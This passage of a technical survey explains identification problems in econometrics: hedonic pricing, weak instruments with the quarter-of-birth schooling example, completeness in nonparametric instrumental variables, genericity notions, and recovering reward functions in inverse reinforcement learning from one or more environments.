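Sampling error is not the only difficulty, because the calculation assumes that marginal discomfort is exactly linear in noise. Suppose it is instead

5z − κ(z − 1)² − t′,

with tolerance t′ = 2 + 2t. These workers choose exactly the same jobs at the same prices as the workers with A = 3, whatever κ is. To tell 3 from 5, the researcher must therefore rule out a bend in discomfort of the same size as the bend in the marginal price. If κ is 0.01, she needs to be sure that discomfort doesn't curve by even 0.01 at two standard deviations from the average job. No theory of noise is that precise.

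Ekeland and colleagues' general result reflects this. If x and e are independent, the joint distribution of noise and x, together with the pay schedule, identifies marginal discomfort only up to constants. These constants are unimportant for some purposes, but one of them is a scale factor K. In the example, K = 1 gives workers with A = 3, while K = 2 gives the workers in the last paragraph. So without further assumptions, we can't tell how strongly workers would respond to the bonus, even when prices are nonlinear. Data that match each worker to her firm don't help either. Ekeland and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of both sides' traits and the job feature adds no identifying information to what each side provides separately.

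To fix K, they assume that marginal discomfort belongs to a known family with finitely many coefficients, such as polynomials up to some degree. The data then give an equation that is linear in those coefficients and in the marginal price. If the family consists of straight lines, the equation involves a constant, z and P′(z). These three functions must be linearly independent to determine K, and they are unless P′(z) is itself a straight line. A second theorem shows that the equilibrium marginal price generically lies outside any such family.

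However, each family has its own exceptional set. The marginal price with the κ term is outside the family of straight lines but inside the family of quadratics. A researcher who allows discomfort to be quadratic therefore faces the problem Brown and Rosen described, and needs a cubic or more complicated bend in the marginal price. The theorem guarantees that such a bend generically exists, but gives no lower limit on its size. Identifying more flexible preferences depends on finer details of the pay schedule.

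If the researcher observes firms' profits as well as prices, she can also recover the curvature of the firm's savings directly, which fixes their scale. Nobody observes workers' utility, so this doesn't work for preferences.

Ekeland and colleagues assume that observed and unobserved tastes enter additively. In *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Nonadditive Hedonic Models*, Heckman, Matzkin and Nesheim later drop this assumption and work out which features of the model a single market can still identify. They find that some separability makes it easier to identify marginal utility and marginal product. In a companion paper, *Simulation and Estimation of Nonadditive Hedonic Models*, they note that little is known about estimating such models in practice, and they simulate equilibria to see how estimators perform.

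Most goods also differ in more than one way. *Identification of Hedonic Equilibrium and Nonseparable Simultaneous Equations* (Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues, 2017) extends identification to several features and several dimensions of unobserved taste. With one of each, researchers usually assume single crossing, which means roughly that people with a higher taste parameter always gain more from an extra unit of the feature. The order of tastes then matches the order of choices. With several features there is no such simple order, and single crossing is replaced with other restrictions on the shape of preferences and technology.

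### An artefact or a real limit

Ekeland and colleagues regard the supposed failure of identification as an artefact. Economists linearised a nonlinear model for convenience, then mistook a property of the linear version for a property of markets. This is a convincing reply to the claim that one market can never identify preferences. The researcher observes pay, so she can check whether the schedule bends rather than arbitrarily assuming a curved marginal price. If she finds a pronounced bend and fits a straight line anyway, she discards that information.

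The theorem helps much less when a researcher's schedule is nearly straight. Abbring and Daljord cited the exactly linear case in their warning about generic results, but the worked example suggests that nearly linear models are a concern too. Falling outside the exceptional set is of little use if the schedule bends so slightly that measuring the bend takes data on millions of workers, or if an equally slight bend in preferences would cancel it. Brown and Rosen were wrong to locate the arbitrary assumptions in the shape of the price schedule, which is observable, but their concern has some merit when applied to the shape of preferences.

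A second market can help when the marginal price bends too little. Suppose workers in another town have the same tastes but, because the firms there are different, the slope of the marginal price is 2 instead of 1. If A is 3, noise levels will be twice as spread out in the second town as in the first. If A is 5, they will be only a third more spread out. Comparing the towns works even when both marginal prices are linear, but only if their workers have the same tastes. Ekeland and colleagues note that researchers could test such an assumption if they could identify preferences within each market. Researchers can't run that test with linear marginal prices, because they can't estimate A separately in each town.

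## Instrumental variables: one point of failure and its neighbourhood

A nearly straight hedonic price schedule identifies workers' tastes in theory, but estimating them takes an enormous sample. The same difficulty arises in the much simpler instrumental variables model, where identification fails at a single value of one parameter but inference is unreliable at all the values around it.

An instrument is a variable that affects a treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Rainfall was the instrument in the crop market. People with more schooling earn more, but some of the gap may be due to ability, so an ordinary regression of pay on schooling doesn't isolate the effect of school. In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger addressed this by using the season in which American men were born as an instrument for schooling. School laws typically make children start in the autumn of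 the year they turn six and let them leave at 16. Children born in January are therefore older when they start than children born in December, and they can leave with less schooling.

Let π be the effect of the instrument on the treatment and b the effect of the treatment on the outcome. If the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment, its effect on the outcome is πb. The data determine π and πb, and dividing πb by π gives b. *Problems With Instrumental Variables Estimation* (Bound, Jaeger and Baker, 1995) reports that among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter of the year had about 0.1 years less schooling than the rest and earned 1.1% less. The ratio implies that a year of school raises pay by 11%.

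If π = 0, both effects are zero and any value of b fits. The points where identification fails form a line in the plane of all pairs (π, b), and every point on that line gives the same data. The exceptions therefore have measure zero in both the parameter space and the space of possible data. The model can also produce almost every pair of effects, so this generic claim isn't empty in the way that Fang and Wang's was.

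### What a small π does to an estimate

Suppose a year of school raises pay by 10%. One instrument adds a full year of schooling and another adds a tenth of a year. In both cases, the estimated effect on schooling has a standard error of 0.08 years and the estimated effect on pay has a standard error of 1 percentage point.

| Sampling error | Estimate of b if π = 1 | Estimate of b if π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
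| None | 10/1.00 = 10% | 1/0.10 = 10% |
| Schooling effect 0.08 too high, pay effect 1 too low | 9/1.08 = 8.3% | 0/0.18 = 0% |
| Schooling effect 0.08 too low, pay effect 1 too high | 11/0.92 = 12.0% | 2/0.02 = 100% |
| Schooling effect 0.12 too low, pay effect 1 too high | 11/0.88 = 12.5% | 2/(−0.02) = −100% |

These are ordinary errors, none larger than one and a half standard errors. Although b is identified in both columns, the errors affect its estimate much more when the instrument is weak. With the strong instrument, they move the estimate by two or three points. With the weak one, the estimate can be anything from a doubling of pay to a complete loss of pay, and the estimated sign of π is wrong in about one sample in ten.

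More data would shrink these errors, but not the error from a flaw in the instrument. If being born in winter also lowers pay by an amount d that has nothing to do with school, the estimate of b is off by d/π however large the sample is. If d is half a percentage point, the estimate is off by half a point when π = 1 and by five points when π = 0.1.

Bound and colleagues think that quarter of birth has this flaw. In the 1980 census, the families of small children born in the first quarter had incomes about 2.4% lower than other families. Studies of how income passes from one generation to the next suggest that about 40% of such a gap persists, so men born in the first quarter would earn about 0.95% less even with the same schooling. That is nearly all of the 1.1% gap in earnings. If that is right, the remaining 0.15% implies that a year of school raises pay by 1.5% instead of 11%. The figure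 is rough because it applies an income gap among children of the late 1970s to men born in the 1930s, although Bound and colleagues expect that the earlier gap was larger. A slight violation of the exclusion restriction, which would do little harm if π were large, makes the estimate nearly worthless when π is small.

### Instruments made of random numbers

Angrist and Krueger had a sample of 329,509 men, so sampling error seemed unlikely to matter much. To gain precision, they let the effect of birth quarter differ by year of birth and, in some versions, by state of birth, which raised the number of instruments from three to as many as 180.

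At Krueger's suggestion, Bound and colleagues replaced each man's quarter of birth with a random one and re-estimated four of the models, 500 times each. A random quarter has no effect on schooling, so π is exactly zero and the data contain no information about b.

| Number of instruments | Estimate with real quarters (standard error) | F statistic | Average estimate with random quarters (average standard error) |
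|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.1% (1.6) | 4.7 | 6.2% (3.7) |
| 28 | 6.0% (2.9) | 1.6 | 6.1% (3.9) |
| 180 | 8.3% (0.9) | 2.4 | 6.0% (1.5) |
| 178 | 8.1% (1.1) | 1.9 | 6.0% (1.5) |

The random instruments gave plausible estimates. With 180 of them, a typical result was that a year of school raises pay by 6.0%, give or take 3 percentage points, and nearly every run would have led a researcher to reject the hypothesis that school has no effect. A reader could not have told from these estimates or standard errors that the instruments were random.

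The estimates are close to 6.3%, which is what an ordinary regression gives in the same data. The method first predicts schooling from the instruments and then relates pay to the prediction. With 180 useless instruments, the prediction picks up chance patterns in who got more schooling. The men with more schooling also have more ability, in the usual proportion to their schooling, so the second step reproduces the ordinary regression, including the bias the instruments were supposed to remove.

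The F statistic measures how well the instruments jointly predict schooling, and a low value is a warning sign. It averages about 1 for random instruments. Bound and colleagues calculate that, with 100 instruments, the bias is 50% of an ordinary regression's when the population counterpart of F is 1, and 9% when it is 10.

The exercise doesn't prove that the real quarters were useless. The real estimate of 8.3% is at the 95th percentile of the estimates from random quarters, and with only three instruments F was 13.5, high enough for Bound and colleagues to consider this bias negligible. But the exercise does show that a researcher with a third of a million observations could be exactly at the exceptional point and not notice.

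### Confidence sets that must sometimes be infinite

Dufour (1997) proved in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics With Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* that no correction to the standard errors can work.

A valid 95% confidence set contains the true b at least 95% of the time, whatever the parameter values are. If b is 5,000% and π is tiny but not zero, a valid set must contain 5,000% at least 95% of the time. The data then look almost exactly as they would if π were zero, so by continuity the set must contain 5,000% at least 95% of the time when π is zero too. The same argument applies to 50,000%, to −5,000% and to every other number, and when π is zero the distribution of the data is the same for all of them. A valid set must therefore be unbounded at least 95% of the time when π = 0, and nearly as often when π is close to zero. Since any data that can occur when π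 = 0 can also occur when it isn't, the set must have some chance of being unbounded at every value of π.

The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is always bounded, so Dufour concludes that its true confidence level is zero. This means that for any coverage rate above zero, however low, some parameter values give a lower one. The interval still works well when the instrument is strong. Bootstrapping, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data, doesn't help as long as it produces bounded intervals.

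The theorem still holds if the researcher assumes that π is not zero. That assumption removes the whole exceptional set, so every remaining parameter value is identified, but inference is exactly as hard as before because the proof uses only values near the removed line. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the researcher would have to assume that π is at least some definite distance from zero, and a claim of generic identification does not provide that distance.

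Dufour recommends a method that Anderson and Rubin had proposed almost half a century earlier. To test whether b could be 50%, the method subtracts 50% of pay for each year of schooling and checks whether the instrument still predicts what is left. If 50% is the true effect, the instrument shouldn't predict the remainder. The confidence set consists of all values of b that pass this test.

In the example with π = 0.1, suppose that the sample gives exactly the true effects, 0.1 years and 1%. The remainder for b = 50% is 1 − 5 = −4. Its standard error is √(1² + (50 × 0.08)²), or about 4.1, if the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, so 50% passes. For b = −500% the remainder is 51 and its standard error is 40, which also passes. Every number passes, so the confidence set is the whole line. The usual interval would run from −15% to 35%. With the strong instrument the two methods nearly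 agree. The confidence set runs from 7.7% to 12.8%, and the usual interval from 7.5% to 12.5%.

With one instrument, the Anderson–Rubin set is unbounded exactly when the estimate of π is not significantly different from zero. It is then reasonable to conclude that the data do not bound b. With several instruments, the set can also be empty, which is evidence against the model. This can happen when the instruments imply conflicting values of b.

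The same difficulty arises in other models where the quantity of interest is a ratio. Suppose a share λ of this year's output carries over to next year, and a policy adds 1 unit every year. The policy's long-run effect is 1/(1 − λ), which is 50 if λ = 0.98 and 100 if λ = 0.99, and is undefined if λ = 1. An economist who can't distinguish these values of λ can't put an upper limit on the long-run effect.

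Following Bound and colleagues, applied researchers routinely report the F statistic, and a common rule of thumb treats a value below 10 as a sign of weak instruments. A researcher who reports no interval when the value is below 10 in effect reports an unbounded one, which is at least the kind of answer that Dufour's theorem requires. But the intervals she does report may not have their stated coverage, and if researchers publish only studies that pass the cutoff, they select samples in which the instrument looks stronger than it is. In a later review, *Identification, weak instruments, and statistical inference in econometrics*, Dufour (2003) again prefers tests like Anderson and Rubin's, whose error rates don't depend on the strength of the instrument, so a researcher who uses one needn't first decide whether her instrument is weak.

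### Identified points where estimators misbehave

Inference can also fail at an identified point. Sargan (1983), in *Identification and Lack of Identification*, studied models that are linear in the variables and identified, but whose estimators don't have the usual bell-shaped distribution even in very large samples.

A simpler model than his illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the observations are normal with mean θ³ and variance one. Cubing is one-to-one, so every θ is identified, including zero. But the slope of θ³ is zero at θ = 0, so small changes in θ there hardly affect the data. With a million observations, the standard error of the mean is 0.001. If θ = 1, the resulting error in θ is about 0.0003. If θ = 0, the natural estimate of θ is the cube root of a number like 0.001 or −0.001, so the error is about 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a million times as many observations. The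 estimates also cluster around −0.09 and 0.09, with few near the true value of zero.

Other small values of θ are affected too. If θ = 0.05, the mean is 0.000125, an eighth of its standard error, so a million observations cannot distinguish this value of θ from zero. The point that causes the trouble need not be the true value, as in the simulation where a million agents' choices left β and δ poorly separated.

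The rank conditions in earlier sections would put θ = 0 in the exceptional set because the derivative vanishes there. Identification does not require excluding this value, so rank conditions can exclude more values than necessary. The exclusion is still a fair warning for practical researchers.

More recent work looks for such points in the method of moments, a general approach that includes instrumental variables. Poskitt (2023), in *On GMM Inference*, derives the distributions of estimators without assuming that the derivatives have full rank. *Detecting Identification Failure in Moment Condition Models* (2019) proposes a matrix that becomes singular when identification fails, either globally or to first order, as it does at θ = 0 here. The matrix also helps locate the coefficients responsible.

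### Completeness: the rank condition for an unknown curve

So far we have assumed that each year of schooling has the same effect on pay. Suppose instead that pay is g(x) plus an error, where x is years of schooling and g is an unknown function. The error may be related to schooling, but it averages zero at every value w of the instrument. Then, among people with the same w, average pay equals the average of g(x).

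Another function fits equally well if it differs from g by some δ(x) whose average given w is zero for every w. The distribution of schooling given the instrument is called *complete* if the only such δ is zero. Completeness is therefore the condition for identifying g, as π ≠ 0 is the condition for identification in the linear model.

With finitely many levels of schooling, completeness is a rank condition on a table of probabilities. Suppose people have 10, 12 or 16 years of schooling, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at one value of the instrument and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 at the other. If g rises by 2 at 10 years, falls by 8 at 12 years and rises by 7 at 16 years, its average change is 1.0 − 2.4 + 1.4 = 0 at the first value and 0.4 − 3.2 + 2.8 = 0 at the second, so the change can't be detected from the data. Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so completeness fails for every 2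 × 3 table. With a third value of the instrument, it fails only if the determinant of the 3 × 3 table is zero, and the tables for which this happens have measure zero.

Many real instruments take only two values. Loh (2019), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Independent, Discrete Instruments*, narrows down g further by assuming that the error's whole distribution, not just its average, is the same at both values. If the instrument changes the probability of every group of schooling levels except the full set, then equating the error's first three moments across the two values leaves at most six candidates for g in the three-level case. Equating the fourth moment as well leaves one, except for a set of possible third moments of the error that is negligible both topologically and in measure. But however the instrument shifts schooling, as long as every level keeps a positive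 probability, some error distribution allows two different functions to fit.

If schooling and the instrument vary continuously, the table has infinitely many rows and columns. Suppose the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Completeness then fails only at r = 0, again a single point. But averaging over people with the same w flattens the finer features of g. If g is written as a sum of suitable polynomials, the component of degree j shrinks by a factor of rʲ. With r = 0.5, the straight-line part is halved, the fifth-degree part shrinks to 1/32 of its size and the tenth-degree part to about 1/1,000. To recover the tenth-degree part, the researcher has to multiply her estimate of the shrunken part by about 1,000. This multiplies the sampling error too, so even a strong instrument gives imprecise estimates of the fine detail of g.

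*Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2009) describes a further complication in nonlinear models. A full-rank derivative guarantees local identification when there are finitely many parameters, but not when there are infinitely many. In the paper's example, the unknown is an infinite list of numbers, all of them truly zero. For each number a, the data reveal f(a), where f is zero only at 0 and 1 and has a slope of one at 0. Each number alone is locally identified, because the only other value that fits the data is a full unit away. But the distance between lists gives less weight to later entries, so a list with zeros in the first million places and ones afterwards is extremely close to the truth, and it fits the data perfectly. Lists in which the ones start later are closer still. Chen and colleagues restore local identification by limiting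 how far g may differ from the truth in the features that the data hardly reveal, which in some settings amounts to assuming that the difference is smooth.

### Two ways of being negligible

If nobody can prove that a particular distribution is complete, one can try to prove that almost all distributions are. For parametric models like those McManus studied, "almost all" can mean all but a set of zero volume, but there is no such volume in infinitely many dimensions.

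Stinchcombe (2002) explains the reason in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics*. In a space with infinitely many perpendicular axes, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many balls of radius 1/4, one centred half a unit from its centre along each axis. These smaller balls don't touch, because their centres are about 0.71 apart. A reasonable notion of volume shouldn't change when a set is moved, so they all have the same volume. If that volume is positive, the unit ball has infinite volume, and if it is zero, whole balls are negligible.

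One substitute is the topological notion, based on open and dense sets, that Ekeland and colleagues used for hedonic prices. A set that is negligible in this sense is called *meagre*.

The other substitute is closer to probability. A set is *shy* if some distribution of random steps, confined to a compact set, gives zero chance of landing in the set from any starting point. For example, the functions on the unit interval that average zero form a shy set. If you add a constant drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 to any function, at most one value of the constant makes the average zero, and the chance of drawing that value is zero. The complement of a shy set is called *prevalent*. In finite dimensions, the shy sets are the sets of measure zero.

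The two notions can contradict each other even on the number line. One example is the topologically generic set of zero length from the discussion of hedonic prices. Its complement is meagre but contains all of the line's length. If a model identifies θ exactly when θ is in the generic set, then the model is generically identified in the topological sense but identified almost nowhere in the sense of length.

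Stinchcombe found that the topological notion has an odd implication for instruments, because a generic random variable in this sense determines everything else that is random in the model. An arbitrarily small change to any variable can encode the values of all the others in its distant decimal places. Pay would then be an exact function of quarter of birth. He conjectures that the variables with this property form a shy set, which would favour prevalence.

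Prevalence also has a problem, because probabilities have to sum to one and probability distributions therefore form a shy subset of the larger space that mathematicians normally work in. A statement can be true of almost all members of that space and still fail for every probability distribution. Anderson and Zame solved this in 2001 by defining shyness relative to a convex set, such as the set of all probability distributions. The random steps must stay inside the convex set, and it must be possible to keep them arbitrarily close to any chosen member.

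Another difficulty, which is harder to remove, is that Lewbel's picture of generic identification doesn't carry over. In that picture, the true parameter is drawn at random and almost surely misses the exceptions. Stinchcombe points out that for every probability distribution on these infinite-dimensional spaces, there is some shy set that contains the function g with probability one. So proving that the exceptions are shy doesn't show that they are improbable.

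He also gives a result that looks much like the flaw in Fang and Wang's proof. When the distribution of schooling given the instrument smooths out fine detail, as it does in the normal example, the outcomes for which *any* suitable g exists form a shy set, so almost all conceivable outcomes fit no g. A researcher who uses this model has therefore already restricted herself to a negligible set of outcomes and can only sensibly ask what is generic within that set.

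### Generic completeness

According to Chen and colleagues, Andrews showed in 2011 that completeness is generic in a sense related to prevalence. His result requires that schooling and the instruments vary continuously, that there are at least as many instruments as treatments, and that the only other restriction on the distribution of the treatments given the instruments is a mild regularity condition.

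Chen and colleagues prove a similar result with a short argument. They describe the link between treatment and instrument by a list of numbers λ₁, λ₂, … that measure how much of each feature of g remains after averaging. In the normal example, these numbers are the powers of r. Completeness fails only if one of them is zero. If each λ is drawn from a continuous distribution, each has probability zero of equalling zero, and because the list is countable, the probability that any of them equals zero is also zero. Chen and colleagues don't require the draws to be independent, because the laws of probability may make some of the numbers depend on others.

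These claims have content because they range over relations between treatment and instrument, which the model leaves open. Chen and colleagues take them as a reason to regard completeness as a weak assumption when there are enough continuous instruments. But they add that their construction "does not regulate in any way the strength of identification" and so can't guide the choice of an inferential method. For example, each λⱼ could be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/1,000ʲ. With probability one, none of them would be zero and completeness would hold, but no realistic sample would reveal more than the first one or two features of g.

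Berry and Haile (2018) use the topological notion in a supplement to their work on nonparametric simultaneous equations, the modern form of the supply and demand problem. They show that their identification conditions hold for an open and dense set of error distributions within the class they consider, even if the instruments vary only over a tiny region. They acknowledge that topological definitions fall short of a satisfactory notion of "typical". Because the result holds however little the instruments vary, it also clearly indicates that genericity and strength are separate.

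### Why no test can confirm completeness

In the linear model, a researcher can test whether π is zero. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2013) show in *On the Testability of Identification in Some Nonparametric Models With Endogeneity* that, under the conditions they give, any test of whether completeness fails has power no greater than its size. If a test concludes that completeness holds at most 5% of the time when completeness fails, it also reaches that conclusion at most 5% of the time when completeness holds, so it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. They reach the same conclusion about testing identification directly in some models of quantiles, such as median pay.

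A simple construction makes this plausible. Take any complete joint distribution of schooling and the instrument that has a density. Lay a fine grid over the plane and replace the density in each cell with its average there. Let δ be +1 on the left half of each schooling interval and −1 on the right half. Since the new density is constant within each cell, δ averages zero at every value of the instrument, so completeness fails. For any given sample size, a fine enough grid makes samples from the old and new distributions practically indistinguishable. A test that rarely finds completeness by mistake under the new distribution must therefore rarely detect it under the old one.

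This is an instance of a general criterion due to Le Cam, which *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) extends. When all the distributions have densities with respect to a common measure, a test can do better than chance only if there is a gap between the mixtures of distributions that satisfy one hypothesis and the mixtures of those that satisfy the other, and here there is no gap.

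Completeness can hold generically and still be untestable, just as fractions have zero total length yet lie arbitrarily close to every number. Incomplete distributions lie arbitrarily close to every complete one, so no instrument is at a safe distance from them. Calling the exceptions negligible therefore gives a researcher even less reassurance than in the linear model, where the only exception is π = 0 and a strong instrument is far from it.

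An assumption about g helps. The functions that make completeness fail in the grid construction jump up and down within every cell, and few people believe that pay depends on schooling in that way. Suppose the researcher assumes that g never changes by more than 1 unit per year of schooling, and the cells are a hundredth of a year wide. Two candidates that differ only by fluctuations that average out within each cell can then be at most 0.02 units apart. The model is still not point identified, but for these candidates the failure is too small to matter. The researcher has to defend the slope limit using what she knows about schools and wages, since no theorem about almost all distributions provides it.

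## Recovering a reward function from an agent's policy

Computer scientists face a problem much like Fang and Wang's when they try to infer a goal from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a numerical reward, and an agent such as a robot searches for behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the earliest treatments in 2000.

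An agent's behaviour can simply be copied if its environment will stay the same. The reward matters for predicting what the agent will do when the environment changes, which is the use Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) have in mind in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that decision rules estimated under one economic policy will shift under another.

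Ng and Russell assume that the agent always takes the best action, so its behaviour reveals little about its reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell picked one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to choose, but it adds no evidence about the agent.

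### The logit model under another name

Much of the later theory uses an agent that randomises. For taking action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s, a) plus a bonus for being unpredictable, which equals the entropy of its choice probabilities. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The policy that best balances reward against unpredictability makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

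Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δE[V(s′)],

s′ is the next state, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, for example, the agent takes the first 73% of the time.

These are the equations of the dynamic discrete choice model with extreme value shocks and no present bias.

| Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
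| Option i in state x | Action a in state s |
| Payoff uᵢ(x) | Reward r(s, a) |
| Value Wᵢ(x) | Value Q(s, a) |
| Choice probability Pᵢ(x) | Policy π |
| Random shocks to payoffs | Bonus for unpredictability |

Economists attribute the variation in an agent's behaviour to shocks that they can't see, and computer scientists attribute it to deliberate randomisation, which the agent's entropy bonus rewards. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two models imply the same distribution of states and actions when the shocks have mean zero and the entropy bonus has the matching weight, so no amount of this data can show which model is right.

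The earlier results on time-consistent agents therefore apply here too, including the negative result that Magnac and Thesmar stated in 2002. Economists wanted to learn the discount factor δ, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually take δ as known and try to recover only the reward. Even when δ is known, the agent's policy in a single environment is not enough to determine the reward.

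### One environment identifies the reward nowhere

The policy satisfies ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − δE[V(s′)].

The true reward satisfies this equation with the true V. But Cao and colleagues prove that if we assign an arbitrary number V(s) to each state and compute r from the equation, an agent with that reward will have exactly the policy π.

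With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy contains only n(k − 1) free numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves n numbers undetermined whatever the true reward is, so counting also shows that the model is not identified for any reward function.

Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a term of the form Φ(s) − δE[Φ(s′)], where Φ assigns a number to each state. Computer scientists call adding such a term *potential shaping*. The term adds Φ(s′) to the agent's reward when it arrives in state s′, but subtracts the discounted expected value of Φ(s′) one period earlier, when the agent takes the action that leads there. The two cancel, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

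Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a hall, with δ = 0.5. A "hold" button keeps it where it is and a "go" button takes it to the other room. In either room, it has an 80% chance of pressing the button that leads to the kitchen. The table shows three rewards that produce this policy, and how the robot would act under each if an engineer swapped the two buttons and the robot learned how they now work.

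| Reward | Kitchen, hold | Kitchen, go | Hall, hold | Hall, go | Chance of choosing the kitchen after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For pressing certain buttons | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 20% |
| For being in the kitchen | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| With "hold" set to zero | 0 | −2.77 | 0 | 2.77 | 2% |

Under the first reward, pressing one button in each room earns a reward 1.39 higher than pressing the other, and the future is equally good in both rooms. Since exp(1.39) is 4, the robot presses the better button four times as often as the other. Under the second, a period in the kitchen is worth 2.77 more than a period in the hall. The robot gets to the kitchen one period after pressing the button that leads there, so that button's advantage is discounted to half of 2.77, or 1.39 again.

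The swap distinguishes the two cases because a robot that values the kitchen will press the other button and still get there, while one that values certain buttons will keep pressing them and end up mostly in the hall.

The third reward follows the economists' convention that a reference option has zero reward in every state. Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true of behaviour in the original environment, where the convention doesn't rule out any policy. But after the swap it leads to a prediction of 2%, and the data don't favour that figure over 20% or 80%.

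### A second environment

If the robot has the same reward before and after the swap, a researcher who sees both policies can tell which reward it has. Applying the formula for r in each environment and equating the results gives

ln π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − δ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = ln π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − δ₂E₂[V₂(s′)],

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the n values of V₁ and the n values of V₂. The equations are linear, so whether they have a unique solution depends on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors.

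The rank can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. Cao and colleagues had already proved that two environments are enough under an equivalent condition that is harder to check. In the robot example, the rank is 3, as required. If the robot still chooses the kitchen 80% of the time after the swap, only the reward for being in the kitchen fits both policies, up to a constant.

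A second discount factor can replace a second set of dynamics in identifying the reward. If the robot had δ = 0, it would press the button that leads to the kitchen 80%, 50% or 94% of the time under the three rewards in the table, because only the immediate reward would count. With the same dynamics and two different discount factors, the reward is identified up to a constant if the actions differ enough in where they lead. A researcher can easily arrange this for simulated robots. With people, she would need two groups who want the same things but differ in patience, and she would already need to know their discount factors.

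Cao and colleagues tested both cases on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They first ran a numerical search from six random starting points using only the policy for δ = 0.95, and it fitted the policy almost perfectly but returned the wrong reward. When they added the policy for δ = 0.25, the search recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

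### Almost all pairs of environments

The rank condition holds for almost all pairs of environments, by the same argument used for latent class models. The rank falls below 2n − 1 only if certain determinants are all zero, and each determinant is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. One pair with rank 2n − 1 is therefore enough to prove that the exceptions have measure zero. The robot example gives such a pair for any number of rooms. If the n rooms form a ring, "go" leads to the next room, and the two buttons are swapped in the second environment, the rank is 2n − 1 for any shared discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

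Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35, the highest possible, in all 100 trials. Given the argument above, any other result would have pointed to a bug.

Here "generic" applies to environments, as it applied to whole models in McManus's work. The rank condition doesn't involve the reward, so a given pair of environments identifies either every reward up to a constant or none. The generic claim is useful to a researcher who hasn't yet built her two environments and hopes that any two will work. Once she knows what they are, she can compute the rank instead.

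### What real environments have in common

Researchers usually change part of one environment rather than draw environments at random, and the parts that stay the same can prevent identification.

The clearest case is a variable that the agent can't influence, such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market. Suppose the robot receives a bonus on rainy days. The robot can't make it rain, so the bonus doesn't affect its behaviour, whether the climate is wet or dry. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

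Environments in which the agent's actions don't affect the weather have measure zero among all possible environments, because the probability of rain tomorrow must be exactly the same after every action. But actual weather meets this condition, and most economic models include some variable that the agent's actions don't affect. An economist would readily impose such equalities in Rust's bus problem and Fang and Wang's mammography model.

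Variables that the agent does control can cause the same failure. Suppose the robot has a battery, and the two environments differ in the layout of the rooms but not in how actions drain or charge the battery. If Φ depends only on the battery's charge, its expected value next period after any action is the same in both environments. If the discount factors are also equal, potential shaping with Φ changes the reward by the same amount in both, and neither policy changes. Adding a second environment therefore removes only the ambiguity that is affected by how it differs from the first.

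Rolland and colleagues report an example from finance. A firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level that it can't influence. With 20 levels of each there are 400 states, so the rank would have to be 799 to identify the reward up to a constant. In two environments that differed only in the volatility of productivity, the rank was 552. The rewards that fit both policies therefore form a 248-dimensional space, including the constant. Bonuses that depend only on productivity account for 20 of these dimensions. Much of the rest presumably comes from what the environments share, such as the rule that turns investment into capital.

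A change that affects every move works better. On a grid of 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues made each move go astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The rank condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant.

### Assuming more about the reward

One environment can be enough if the researcher restricts the reward. For instance, she might assume that it depends on the state but not the action, as the value of being in a kitchen plausibly does. Only the second reward in the robot table has this property. The assumption is partly testable, because many policies don't fit any such reward. If the robot chose the kitchen 80% of the time from the hall but 70% of the time from the kitchen, she would have to reject the assumption.

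An agent's policy can fail to identify its reward even when the reward depends only on the state. Suppose a robot alternates between a day area and a night area whatever it does, and discounts future rewards by a factor δ per step. Raising the reward in every day room by 1 and lowering it in every night room by 1/δ then has no effect on the robot's choices. Cao and colleagues show that an earlier theorem by Fu, Luo and Levine about state-only rewards was stated too loosely to exclude all such cases, and they give a corrected condition.

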